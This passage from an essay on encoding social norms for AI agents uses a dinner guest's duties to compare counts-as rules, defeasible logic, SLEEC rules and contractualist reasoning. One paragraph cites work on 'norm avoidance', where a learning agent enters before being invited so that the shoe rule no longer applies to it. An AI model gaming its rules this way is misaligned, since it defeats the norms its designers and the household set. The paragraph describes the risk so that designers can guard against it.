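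The agent's behavior also depends on whether the designer uses the combined proposition as a filter or as a goal. The filter applies only to the agent's own acts, much like the constraint that Sen's diner imposes on herself. Unlike the value-filter model, Sen's scheme then adds a ranking for choosing among the permitted options. If the agent's goal were that no guest takes the last apple, it would have a reason to interfere with the other guests, and it might move the apple away when one of them reached for the bowl.

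## Rules that mention roles, households and contexts

The proposition "a guest has taken the last apple uninvited at a table where the custom is to leave it" mentions a role and a custom, but an agent that stores it as a single unit can't use either. The agent can't infer from it that this guest should also take their shoes off, or that the table and the hall belong to the same family. Predicates with variables can express such connections. For example, guest(x, h) is true whenever person x is a guest of household h, so a rule containing it can apply to any person in any household.

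### What counts as becoming a guest

A person's physical features and location don't make them a guest. The philosopher Searle (2006) argues in *Social Ontology* that facts of this sort exist because people accept constitutive rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, a certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in American society. Such rules can build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and the promise may count as entering a contract. Such a status brings rights and duties, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want.

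Searle imagines a community whose wall decays until only a line of stones remains. The line still serves as a boundary if people accept that they may not cross it. A doormat can work the same way, since nothing physical stops a visitor from stepping off it in boots. Searle's dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but can't see him score a touchdown, because it can't represent that status. Similarly, an agent whose propositions cover only the positions of people and shoes can represent that someone has come through the door, but not that a guest has arrived.

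In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot expressed Searle's formula in logic with the connective ⇒s, which means "counts as, in institution s". Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, give the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as making a bid. They treat this as a default rule, which holds unless a recognised exception applies, because someone who raises a hand and scratches their head hasn't made a bid.

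*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, adds roles with the formula α ⇝r β, which means that doing α while in role r counts as doing β. For example, certain gestures count as marrying a couple if the person making them is acting as a priest. The host of a dinner party has a similar power. "Keep your shoes on" releases a guest from the rule about taking shoes off if the host says it, but not if another guest does.

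In this logic, people can gain and lose roles, but only through an act that counts as changing their roles. The counts-as rules can never change, which Herzig and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A designer who expects a family to give up its custom should therefore store the custom as a fact rather than in a counts-as rule.

### Institutions and guards

A constitutive rule determines who is a guest, but not what guests have to do. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, combine roles and duties in an "institution", written ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩, where Arts are artefacts such as goods or a cash register. One norm for a shop is must((Buyer, Pays, Cash)), which names no particular buyer. A separate "grounding" links the roles to actual people or robots, the acts to behaviours and the artefacts to objects, so the same shop rules can govern many markets.

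For a home, a designer might write the norm must((Guest, TakesOff, Shoes)). In Tomic and colleagues' definition, an agent fulfils a "must" norm by performing the act at least once, with any artefact. If a robot uses one behaviour for removing any piece of clothing, it can fulfil the norm by taking off its scarf. It can also wait and take its shoes off on the way out. Two other operators prevent this. "MustUse" also checks the artefact, and "before" puts two acts in order, so the designer can require guests to take off their shoes before they enter the living room.

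A grounding can give an agent a role only if the agent can perform the acts that go with it. This suits robots in a shop, but it would mean that someone who can't walk without orthopaedic shoes could not be a guest. It seems better to say that they are a guest to whom the duty to remove shoes doesn't apply. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), which charts possible economic institutions for artificial agents, treats positions and their occupants as part of the institution, and the agents' abilities and ways of deciding as separate inputs.

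*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) proposes guard formulas for agents that work with numbers instead of norms. A context specification is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where the function f updates the agent's values when the guard φ is true. In one example, an agent decides every ten minutes whether to turn off a light. Having the light off is always worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 by day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning off the light would give 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent leaves it on. At night it would give 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent turns it off. The agent also turns it off by day, because people can still see without it.

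Wyner and colleagues' value filter failed in the shoes case because its scores could not depend on the household. With a guard, the score for "shoes on" under respect could be 2 by default, which passes, and drop to 1 when the formula "this household takes its shoes off" is true. Dennis and colleagues' program, JUNO, resets to its default values in every reasoning cycle before it applies the updates, so the score would return to 2 once the guest had left. Dennis and colleagues point out that an agent that already reasons in logic hardly needs this mechanism, because it can put the context into the "if" part of a rule.

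### The shoes case in two rules

With these devices, a designer can repair the shoes encoding:

1. invited(x, h) and enters(x, h) ⇒ guest(x, h)
2. guest(x, h) and practice(h, a) and permissible(h, a) ⇒ ought(x, h, a)

Under Rule 1, which is constitutive, entering a household by invitation counts as becoming its guest. Under Rule 2, guests ought to follow a household's permissible practices while they are there. The term practice(h, a) means that household h expects its guests to do a, which may differ from what the residents do.

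Suppose the simulated guest, g, goes to dinner in Ankara. The agent has four facts:

- invited(g, ankara)
- enters(g, ankara)
- practice(ankara, shoes_off)
- permissible(ankara, shoes_off)

The first two facts and rule 1 give guest(g, ankara). This result, the other two facts and rule 2 then give ought(g, ankara, shoes_off).

If the family gives up its custom and someone deletes practice(ankara, shoes_off), the agent can still derive that g is a guest, but rule 2 no longer applies. In ordinary logic, the duty would only be unproved. Governatori and Rotolo's logic adds the tag −∂, which marks a conclusion that the program has shown it cannot reach. The program searches for every rule that could produce the duty and finds only rule 2. That rule requires a practice for which there is no fact or rule, so the program tags the duty −∂.

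The next dinner is in Milan, where the facts are practice(milan, shoes_on) and permissible(milan, shoes_on). The same two rules now give g a duty to keep its shoes on. In a house where women must wait until the men have eaten, the practice exists but the agent's facts don't list it as permissible, so a visiting woman has no duty to wait. The encoding therefore passes both the removal test and the bad-practice test. It also requires the guest to take off brand-new shoes in Ankara, because neither rule mentions dirt.

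This is the strongest case for formalisation. The agent derives the right verdicts from the guest's role, the household's custom and the custom's permissibility, which are close to the facts that most accounts of a guest's duty appeal to. Anyone can inspect the derivation. Because the duty is a conclusion rather than a precondition for walking in, the agent can still break it when someone is choking in the living room.

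If people leave their shoes on the landing, a guest's duty to remove them should begin at the door, because on entering it would be too late. The program also needs a rule that ends the person's status as a guest when they go home.

### Forty rules or one

If ten households each have expectations of guests about shoes, the last apple, the fridge and the washing-up, a designer without variables for households and practices needs forty rules, such as "if g is a guest at household 7 and household 7 permissibly expects guests to leave the last apple, g ought to leave it". With those variables, rule 2 covers all of them. The designer still has to find out forty facts, one for each practice in each household.

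A second visitor would double the forty rules to eighty, but rule 2 already covers everyone. If the designer had forgotten the permissibility condition, adding it would change one line instead of forty or eighty. The verdicts are the same either way, and the program may well expand rule 2 into separate cases when it runs, so the saving is in writing and correcting the rules.

Recent programs contain rules of a similar form. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives working code with separate lists of obligations, permissions and constitutive rules. Under one constitutive rule, a person with a signed contract counts as an employee, and a permission then lets employees into the office. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) assigns duties and powers to particular agents, keeps a list of those currently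 active, and uses rules triggered by events to switch them on and off. A guest's duties could therefore begin on arrival and end on departure.

*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) traces this work back to electronic institutions, software platforms that enforced rules on agents regardless of their internal design, and describes a revival of the idea for agents built on language models. On such a platform, the program's record is decisive, so a bid exists if an auction platform registers it. A home has no such platform, so if the agent's file lists g as a guest and the family thinks g is an intruder, the file is wrong. On Searle's account, the status depends on what people accept, so in someone's home rule 1 can only describe how they use the word "guest", and the description may be inaccurate.

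### A plumber, an aunt, an employer and a burglar

A plumber also enters by invitation. Rule 1 makes the plumber a guest, who then ought to offer to wash up. The designer can add a rule that someone who comes to do paid work doesn't count as a guest, and Governatori and Rotolo's logic allows the designer to rank it above rule 1. But this removes all of a guest's duties at once, and the family may still want the plumber to do something about those boots. Households expect different things of people in different roles, so rule 2 needs a variable r for the role:

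role(x, r, h) and practice(h, r, a) and permissible(h, r, a) ⇒ ought(x, h, a)

The family in Ankara can now expect guests to take their shoes off and plumbers to cover theirs. The rule is still one line, but with three roles the forty facts about practices become 120.

Suppose an aunt lives with the family from January to June. The model in *A Logical Model for Supporting Social Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) would represent this as play(aunt, resident, h, t), where t is the period. In this model, someone who has a role during a period has it during every part of that period, so the aunt is a resident even on a day in March when she is away. When she comes back for dinner in August, Rule 1 makes her a guest, who may not open the fridge uninvited, which most families would find absurd.

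Making her a "family guest" doesn't help by itself, because Gu and colleagues define a sub-role so that everyone who has it also has the wider role. She would still inherit all of a guest's duties. The designer could write an exception for the fridge or list her as a resident all year. Both solutions are consistent with the logic, and nothing in it favors either one. Her closeness to the family is what matters, and it doesn't change on the first of July.

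A guest who is also the host's employer has two roles at once. Gu and colleagues' notation can represent this because it ties each role to a context. She is a guest in the household and an employer in the firm. If she asks the host, "Could you open the window?", her question can count as a request in the household and as an instruction in the firm.

But her position at work still affects what happens at the door. The host says "oh, keep them on", perhaps only because they don't dare ask their boss to take her shoes off. The host has said the right words, so the duty formally lapses. The designer could add a rule that a host's release doesn't count when the guest controls the host's salary. The boss would then have to take her shoes off even if the host really didn't mind.

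An agent might also exploit rule 1. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns that agents which learn from rewards may game the norms their designers give them, and calls this "norm avoidance". To keep its boots on, an agent could walk in before anyone invited it, because it would then not be a guest and would have no duty to take them off. To prevent this, the designer has to make the shoes practice apply to anyone who enters, whatever their role.

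### Who supplies the facts

Dennis and colleagues assume that something outside the agent has already collected the facts it uses to recognise a context. In a home, the residents could supply these facts, for instance by telling a robot the house rules. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition with a benchmark in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, control a simulated household robot. Of its 750 scored episodes, 100 test whether the robot follows norms that the benchmark has explicitly given it, in the home of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. Kim and colleagues report that models tend to do worse when they have to fulfil a request within safety constraints and household rules.

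*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) found a related weakness in ten vision-language models. The models saw household scenes in which each possible act favoured a different value. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default preferences, they chose the wrong act 80% of the time on average.

Written instructions matter because training goes out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix the model's target at the time of data collection, while the world continues to change. With the two rules, someone can update the agent by editing one fact, and the agent derives the new duty from it every time. If that fact is wrong, such as a mistyped house number, the agent derives the wrong duty just as reliably.

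In Alcaraz's system, a learning agent chooses actions, and a symbolic component determines whether a norm applies in the situation. But the symbolic component needs explicit norms, and Alcaraz notes that people often have to write these by hand.

The fact permissible(h, r, a) is harder to supply, because no one can observe it in the hall. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms can encode exclusion and domination, so designers should separate describing a pattern of behaviour from endorsing it. The encoding separates them but contains no procedure for deciding what to endorse. Dennis and colleagues leave open whose values an encoding should capture, who is left out of the consultation, and when society's values should take precedence over an individual's.

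Someone also has to decide whether a practice that nobody has reviewed counts as permissible. If it doesn't, the agent will ignore harmless customs that its designers have never heard of. If it does, then until somebody objects, the agent will tell women to wait for their dinner where that is the custom. *All Together Now* would support counting most unreviewed customs as permissible, since it treats the norms of social roles as presumptively binding.

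If the family can edit both kinds of fact, it can mark its own unjust custom as permissible. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats a rule's level, and how hard the rule is to amend, as design choices. Applied to a home, this would let residents change practice(h, r, a) with a sentence, while changing permissible(h, r, a) would take a slower process involving people outside the household. This division seems sensible, although it gives outsiders a say in how a family eats.

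### When the agent misreads the house

JUNO treats anything missing from its beliefs as false. A guest built this way would conclude that an unfamiliar house has no custom about shoes, and would keep its boots on. A designer can avoid this by adding a fact that records whether anyone has checked the household's customs. If no one has, the agent can ask the host.

Mistaking one household for another has wider effects. If the agent confuses two flats on the same landing, it looks up all four practices for the wrong household, so each verdict may be wrong even though its derivation is valid.

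One context can also contain another. Jones and Sergot accept the principle that if A counts as B and B counts as C in an institution, then A counts as C there. Yamada, in *Count-as Conditionals*, observes that holding the context fixed is natural when it is an institution, but that an arbitrary context can be part of another. For example, the home of a Turkish family can be a context within Milan. If two guards can be true together, JUNO requires their updates to agree on every value they both set. A guard for Milan that scores "shoes on" at 2 and a guard for this household that scores it at 1 violate that requirement, so the designer has to narrow the Milan guard to homes without a custom of their own.

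Dennis and colleagues used model checking, a technique that searches through everything a program could do, to verify a JUNO agent that runs a smart home. They proved that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house, whatever sequence of contexts it has been through. In the same way, a designer could try to prove that an agent that is a guest always tries to take its shoes off when it believes the household expects this. Such a proof covers only what the agent does given its beliefs, so the agent could still fail to notice a fire or what the household expects.

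### The robot's own role

The agent in these examples is a guest, but a robot in a home will more often live there. The family buys it, which hardly counts as an invitation under rule 1. In their standard set-up, Kim and colleagues instruct the model to act as a considerate household member. The agent's duties depend on which role it is given. For example, a guest should keep out of the fridge, but a household robot has to open it to fetch the milk.

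Many human norms also need interpretation before they apply to a robot. Mellema and colleagues give the example of an electric bike, which counts as a bike in Dutch traffic law, although a rule about helmets might still distinguish it from an ordinary bike. A household could decide that a robot's wheels count as shoes if they have been outdoors. The washing-up norm transfers less easily, because a host would have little reason to refuse a robot's offer to wash up.

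Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should align a single-user AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, not with the user's preferences. For a general-purpose system, the relevant standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They think existing training methods already work roughly like this, because raters usually judge whether a model's answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy them. On their account, a good assistant respects the values of the people around it and doesn't carry preferences from one context to another without good reason, so an assistant that had learned to take its shoes off in Ankara would hesitate to do the same in Milan.

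Later work has mostly developed this proposal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, to support people's relationships and institutions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) examines how far people apply the norms of human relationships to AI systems in social roles, and suggests starting from the similarities and differences between human relationships and relationships with AI. This caution is useful because a label such as "household member" brings in expectations that may not fit a machine. For instance, a family can't expect gratitude from its robot and may not want it to have a say in the house rules.

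It is also less clear how an ideal assistant would act when several people live in the house. In one episode of LUDIUS, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, Aria, who then asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. Every frontier model that Kim and colleagues tested had its lowest success rate on the set of episodes about handling several people at once.

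Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that systems affecting several people should follow standards that the stakeholders negotiate, and that ideally none of them could reasonably reject. Without an actual agreement, designers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. The residents of a home can at least discuss what their robot may do. A dinner guest whom the robot films in the hall also has a stake in those rules, but the family has usually settled them before the guest arrives.

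## Whether the exceptions to a norm can be listed

A family can set rules for its guests before they arrive, but it can hardly list all the exceptions. Normally a guest doesn't open the fridge uninvited. But a guest with diabetes may have stored their insulin there, or the host may ask a guest in the kitchen for the milk. An old friend may have helped herself for twenty years, but she ought to ask first at a formal dinner for the host's new in-laws. Most adults would handle all four cases without having thought about them before, whereas the designer of a rule-based agent has to write each one down.

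### Defaults with priorities

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty sets out a logic of default rules, in which X → Y means that X, when true, is a reason for Y. The fridge norm and its exceptions become five defaults, listed here from the lowest priority to the highest:

1. guest → may not open the fridge
2. old friend → may open it
3. formal occasion → may not open it
4. the host has asked or invited them to → may open it
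5. their medicine is inside and due → may open it

One default defeats another if the conditions of both are true, their conclusions conflict, and the first has higher priority. When the old friend comes to the formal dinner, the conditions of the first three defaults are true. Default 2 defeats default 1, and default 3 defeats default 2. Nothing defeats default 3, so she may not open the fridge. In ordinary logic, the first two rules would contradict each other whenever an old friend came to dinner.

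The logic can also represent why the verdict holds. On Horty's basic definition, default 1 stays defeated even though default 3 has defeated the rule that defeated it. The old friend therefore has to ask because the dinner is formal, not because she is a guest, which is the explanation most people would give.

The designer still has to supply the priorities. If nobody ranks default 3 against default 4, Horty's theory allows two sets of conclusions when the host asks for the milk at the formal dinner, one in which the guest may fetch it and one in which the guest may not.

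Some exceptions cancel a reason instead of outweighing it. If a host says "help yourself" to their boss only out of fear, the invitation doesn't count, even though nothing outweighs it. Horty handles such cases with defaults that exclude other defaults from consideration. Once default 4, which relies on the invitation, is excluded, default 1 applies, and the boss should not take food from the fridge.

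### The fridge norm as a SLEEC rule

Engineers who build robots use a simpler format with a similar effect. Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules in 2022 for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each rule has a default and a series of "unless" clauses. In this form, the fridge norm reads:

- **when** a guest wants something from the fridge, **then** they ask the host,
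- **unless** they are an old friend, **in which case** they take it,
- **unless** the occasion is formal, **in which case** they ask the host,
- **unless** the host has asked them to fetch something, **in which case** they fetch it,
- **unless** their medicine is inside and due, **in which case** they take the medicine.

The order of the clauses replaces Horty's priorities. In the version used in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), the last clause whose condition is true determines what the agent does. Five lines cover all sixteen combinations of the four exceptions.

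A rule that lists its exceptions as clauses, and follows the last one that is true, doesn't settle every case well. If the host asks for the milk just when the guest's insulin is due, the last true clause is the one about medicine, so the guest takes the insulin and comes back without the milk. The designer can avoid this by moving the medicine into a separate rule, but has to notice the problem first.

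The word "unless" is also hard to formalise. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue that earlier formalisations, which treat it as a kind of "or", lead to logical inconsistencies. They replace it with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else", in which the first true condition determines what the agent does. A designer who copied the fridge clauses in their present order would therefore get a guest who always asks the host, even when the insulin is due. The designer has to reverse the order, putting medicine first and the default last.

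### What the run-time tests covered

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme. In one rule, if the patient isn't exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

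While the robot runs, a separate layer of software checks these conditions and passes it the resulting obligation. The researchers tested the layer on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, using a small wheeled robot with simulated perceptions. The layer produced the expected obligation every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The researchers also tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, although that prototype doesn't yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest.

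This is good evidence that software can follow such rules reliably and quickly. The tests couldn't reveal a missing exception, because they only combined conditions that the rules already mentioned, and the rules themselves determined the expected answers. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation.

Interviews were better at finding gaps. Four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules in turn. One researcher prompted a new rule for patients who complain during exercise. Another helped rewrite an exception so that the robot asks what to do when a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm.

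The reviewers also disagreed about the reasons for exceptions. One rule lets the robot share a patient's data unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. Two reviewers thought this exception protected the patient's autonomy, and a third thought it was simply a legal requirement. The designers changed the exception's label to match the third reviewer's view. The robot withholds the data under either label, so its verdicts don't show which reason is correct.

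### Conditions that hold to a degree

"Old friend" is a vague condition because people become old friends gradually. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to handle vague conditions in another SLEEC rule. Under that rule, a care robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed.

Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with a case study of a robot that judges whether its user is dressed and whether the user is distressed. The user decides how much each kind of clothing contributes to being dressed. A dress counts for 1, sleepwear for 0.8, trousers or a skirt for 0.5 and a top for 0.4, and the user sets the threshold at 0.8. Trousers and a top add up to 0.9, so a user wearing both is dressed. A sock and a hat, scored at 0.12 and 0.11, add up to 0.23, so a user wearing only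 these is not. Adding more socks doesn't raise the total, because only the highest score within a category counts. The robot judges distress from heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, adjusted for age.

A designer could score friendship in the same way and let guests open the fridge above 0.8. This would suit a norm that relaxes gradually, and a household could set its own threshold. But scoring only makes an existing condition more precise and can't supply one that nobody has thought of. If the formal-occasion clause is missing, the rule will still let an old friend open the fridge in front of the in-laws, however accurately the agent has scored the friendship.

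### The argument against codifying competence

Some philosophers think that a designer could go on adding clauses forever. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of moral principles. Applied to exceptions, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

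1. Every finite list of exceptions meets a case that it gets wrong.
2. Competent people judge that case rightly.
3. Therefore their competence is not knowledge of the list.

Such a case is easy to find for the fridge rule. Suppose the host asks a guest to get the milk, forgetting that the guest's surprise birthday cake is in the fridge. Behind the host, the host's daughter shakes her head at the guest. Under the rule, the guest should go to the fridge, but a tactful guest would find a reason to let someone else go. The designer can add "unless someone else in the household objects", but that exception would also apply when a four-year-old objects because he doesn't want to share the ice cream, and then the guest should still do as the host asks.

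Examples like these make the first premise plausible, but they show only that particular lists fail. Taken literally, the premise is probably false. A guest meets finitely many situations in a lifetime, so a list with the right verdict for each would be finite. But nobody could write or learn such a list, and it would explain nothing. The premise has to be about lists that people could use.

Dancy supports it by arguing that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and not in another. If you lend me a book, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover you stole it from the library. Long friendship is normally a reason to be relaxed about using the host's fridge, but at the dinner for the in-laws it may be a reason to take extra care, because an old friend knows how nervous the host is.

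Horty replies that general rules can produce this pattern. In another of Dancy's examples, the fact that an object looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the object is blue. Horty represents this with a small, fixed set of defaults, one of which excludes the ordinary rule about appearances when the person has taken the drug. His reply seems sound, because reasons that vary from case to case may still vary according to principles, although someone still has to find those principles.

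McDowell draws instead on Wittgenstein's discussion of a pupil who continues a series by adding 2. He argues that even here, no inner grasp of a formula guarantees that the pupil will go on as we do. If he is right, we have one less reason to assume that consistent moral judgement must rest on a hidden code. The argument doesn't rule out such a code, and computers can follow the rule for adding 2 very reliably.

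### When people allow queue-jumping

The second premise is partly empirical. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied the rule against cutting in line, a familiar rule that hardly anyone applies without exceptions. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. Across the three settings, the scenarios gave 25 reasons for cutting in. For example, one customer has dropped their soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich.

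Participants said yes or no to each case. They also rated how much better or worse off the cutter and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. Half of them gave the ratings first, which made no significant difference to their verdicts.

The share of people who allowed queue-jumping varied gradually from case to case, and no simple rule fits this pattern. "Never cut in" would predict low approval throughout, and "cut in only if you don't want the main service" would predict a sharp division between two groups of cases. The verdicts correlated most strongly with the answer to "what if everyone did this?" The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect.

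These results complicate the second premise. It is reasonable to say that competent people judge a case rightly when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If people disagree, either many of them are mistaken or there is no single right answer that a list could fail to include. The argument therefore works best for clear cases, like the birthday cake.

Awad and colleagues also built a model to predict each person's verdict. It extends a standard way of representing conditional preferences, such as "I prefer red wine to white if there is meat". The first of its three layers contains the location and the reason for cutting in, the second contains the ratings, and the third contains the verdict. One version sorts the ratings into four bands and predicts the verdict that was most common in the training data for that combination.

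In a three-page summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that this version predicted 78.7% of verdicts correctly. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, scored the same, although they describe their model as outperforming standard machine learning. Their model trained about five times faster than XGBoost. A random forest scored 76.5% and a support vector machine 71.2%.

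A lookup table predicts people's exceptions as well as anything else in the comparison. But it takes as input each participant's own ratings, including how things would go if everyone cut in, so people have already done much of the moral thinking before the table is used. The reason for cutting in is also one of 25 fixed options, and the table has no entry for any other reason.

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) tests language models on such judgements. It describes a further study with 403 people that added a classroom setting. The study's scenarios vary the delay, the cutter's need and whether cutting in defeats the purpose of the line. For instance, someone whose apple turned out to be rotten has already waited once without getting what they waited for.

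### A procedure instead of a list

In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) replaced some of those human ratings with a computer simulation. They made 39 short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line. Forty-nine people judged how acceptable it was to leave.

For each map, a program calculated what would happen if all eight characters headed straight for the water by the shortest path, getting in each other's way. In one map, a character slips into a narrow passage ahead of the queue. This reduces total waiting time and leaves hardly anyone worse off, but participants condemned it. If all the characters did the same, the passage would jam and they would all be worse off.

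A statistical model that combined this simulation with measures of welfare, harm and inequality fitted the average judgements closely, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.84 when the researchers removed the simulation, and to 0.83 when they instead removed a measure of how many places other characters lost in the order. No participant treated the rule as absolute. The question "what if everyone did it?" helped to predict the judgements of 64% of participants, so the others apparently did not rely on it.

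Kwon and colleagues fitted the model to the same 39 averages that it explains, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Still, the simulation can assess a map that nobody has seen before, and it contains no list of exceptions. This exposes a gap in the argument against codification. Even if competence isn't knowledge of a list, it could be knowledge of a procedure. People who can add any two numbers, for example, know a short procedure rather than a list of all the sums.

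### Three replies and what they give a designer

One reply is that such a procedure must exist, because people learn to judge from a limited number of examples and then judge new cases with a finite brain. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that we couldn't do this unless right acts had some pattern in common. Their argument is persuasive, but the pattern may not be expressible in words like "guest", "friend" or "formal". It might exist only as the strengths of connections between neurons, or as the billions of numbers in a language model. Knowing that the procedure exists would then be little help to a designer who wants an agent whose rules people can inspect.

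Another reply is that defaults don't need a complete list of exceptions. An agent can follow "guests keep out of the fridge" until it recognises an exception, and the designer can add the exception about cakes later without changing the other lines. This is an advantage over strict rules, but until someone adds that line, the agent fetches the milk as confidently as before. A catch-all such as "unless there is a good reason" would cover every case, but the agent would then have to work out what a good reason is.

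Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, suggest giving rule-based theories less weight in novel situations, such as when an ambulance has to enter a park where a rule bans vehicles. The agent must notice that the situation is novel, which is easier with an ambulance than with a cake. Calculating consequences instead also has risks. They imagine a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. The robot saves the insulin because it predicts that the blockade will last, but a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon.

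The most practical reply is that a limited setting may need few exceptions. De Sanctis and colleagues compare their nine rules with a published set of 39 for a self-driving car, which average about one and a half clauses each. A robot with one task in one building might manage with as few. The default for unlisted cases also matters. In the fridge rule, the default is to ask the host, so a missing exception usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary question. This works when the host is nearby, but less well if the host is out when the guest's insulin is due.

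### Reading a rule by what people would agree to

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) offers a different way to find exceptions. It presents contractualism, the view that the right principles are those people would agree to under fair conditions, as a theory of how people make moral judgements. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate, but this usually takes too long, so people rely on shortcuts. Following a rule is one of the easiest. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same takes more effort, and imagining the negotiation in detail takes more still.

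Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose building AI systems that read a rule as a rough summary of an agreement. On this reading, an ordinary car carrying doctors may use a road reserved for emergency vehicles, but an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend may not. A late party on New Year's Eve may go on despite a town's ban on noise after 10 pm if all the neighbours have agreed to it.

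The system also has to decide how hard to think. One formula the proposal offers is to choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, each Δu is one person's gain compared with not cooperating, C is the cost of using the method, and E is the expected value.

Suppose a guest wants a cola. The score for each way of deciding is the guest's gain times the host's gain, minus a penalty for thinking. Following the rule gives the guest 1 and the host 2 and requires no thinking, so it scores 1 × 2 − 0 = 2. Imagining a negotiation raises the guest's gain to 1.2 but carries a penalty of 1, so it scores 1.2 × 2 − 1 = 1.4, and the guest should follow the rule. If the guest instead needs insulin and would gain 5 from the negotiated answer, imagining the negotiation scores 5 × 2 − 1 = 9 and is worth the extra thought.

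The formula's result depends on the units used to measure gains and costs. If we measure both in units a tenth of the size, the rule about the cola scores 10 × 20 = 200 and the negotiation scores 12 × 20 − 10 = 230. The guest should now negotiate over a cola, although only the units have changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise the idea, and a designer who used it would have to justify a particular scale.

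The researchers tested the approach on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. Following the rule gave the right answer in the easy half of the cases, but in the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both halves and used the most computation. Those told to choose a method for each case fell in between.

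The researchers set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist standard, so the experiment can't show that the standard is right. It does show that models can apply the standard when prompted and can save effort on easy cases.

There is some evidence that people also adjust their effort. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, found that people relied less on a general rule when the stakes were higher, though results for language models were mixed. But *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, point out that one could combine other moral theories with limited resources in the same way, so evidence that people save effort doesn't specifically support contractualism.

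"Allow what the people affected would agree to" is itself a short rule, so McDowell could look for a case that it gets wrong. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory can't easily explain many ordinary judgements about beings who can't negotiate. A guest who torments the family's dog does wrong even if nobody at the table minds. The theory also shares a difficulty with Valentini's authenticity condition. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion or manipulation, so before applying the rule the agent has to judge whether the women who wait for their dinner agree freely, which is a moral judgement that the designer hoped to replace with a rule.

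The proposal handles the birthday cake better. If someone reminded the host of the cake, the host would agree at once that the guest should stay away from the fridge, and the agent can work this out without a clause about cakes. But it must know that the cake is there, or at least understand why the daughter is shaking her head. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works towards a probabilistic model of such imagined negotiations. Even with a perfect model of bargaining, an agent would still fetch the milk if it didn't know that people like to keep birthday surprises secret.

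## Finding out a norm that nobody has stated

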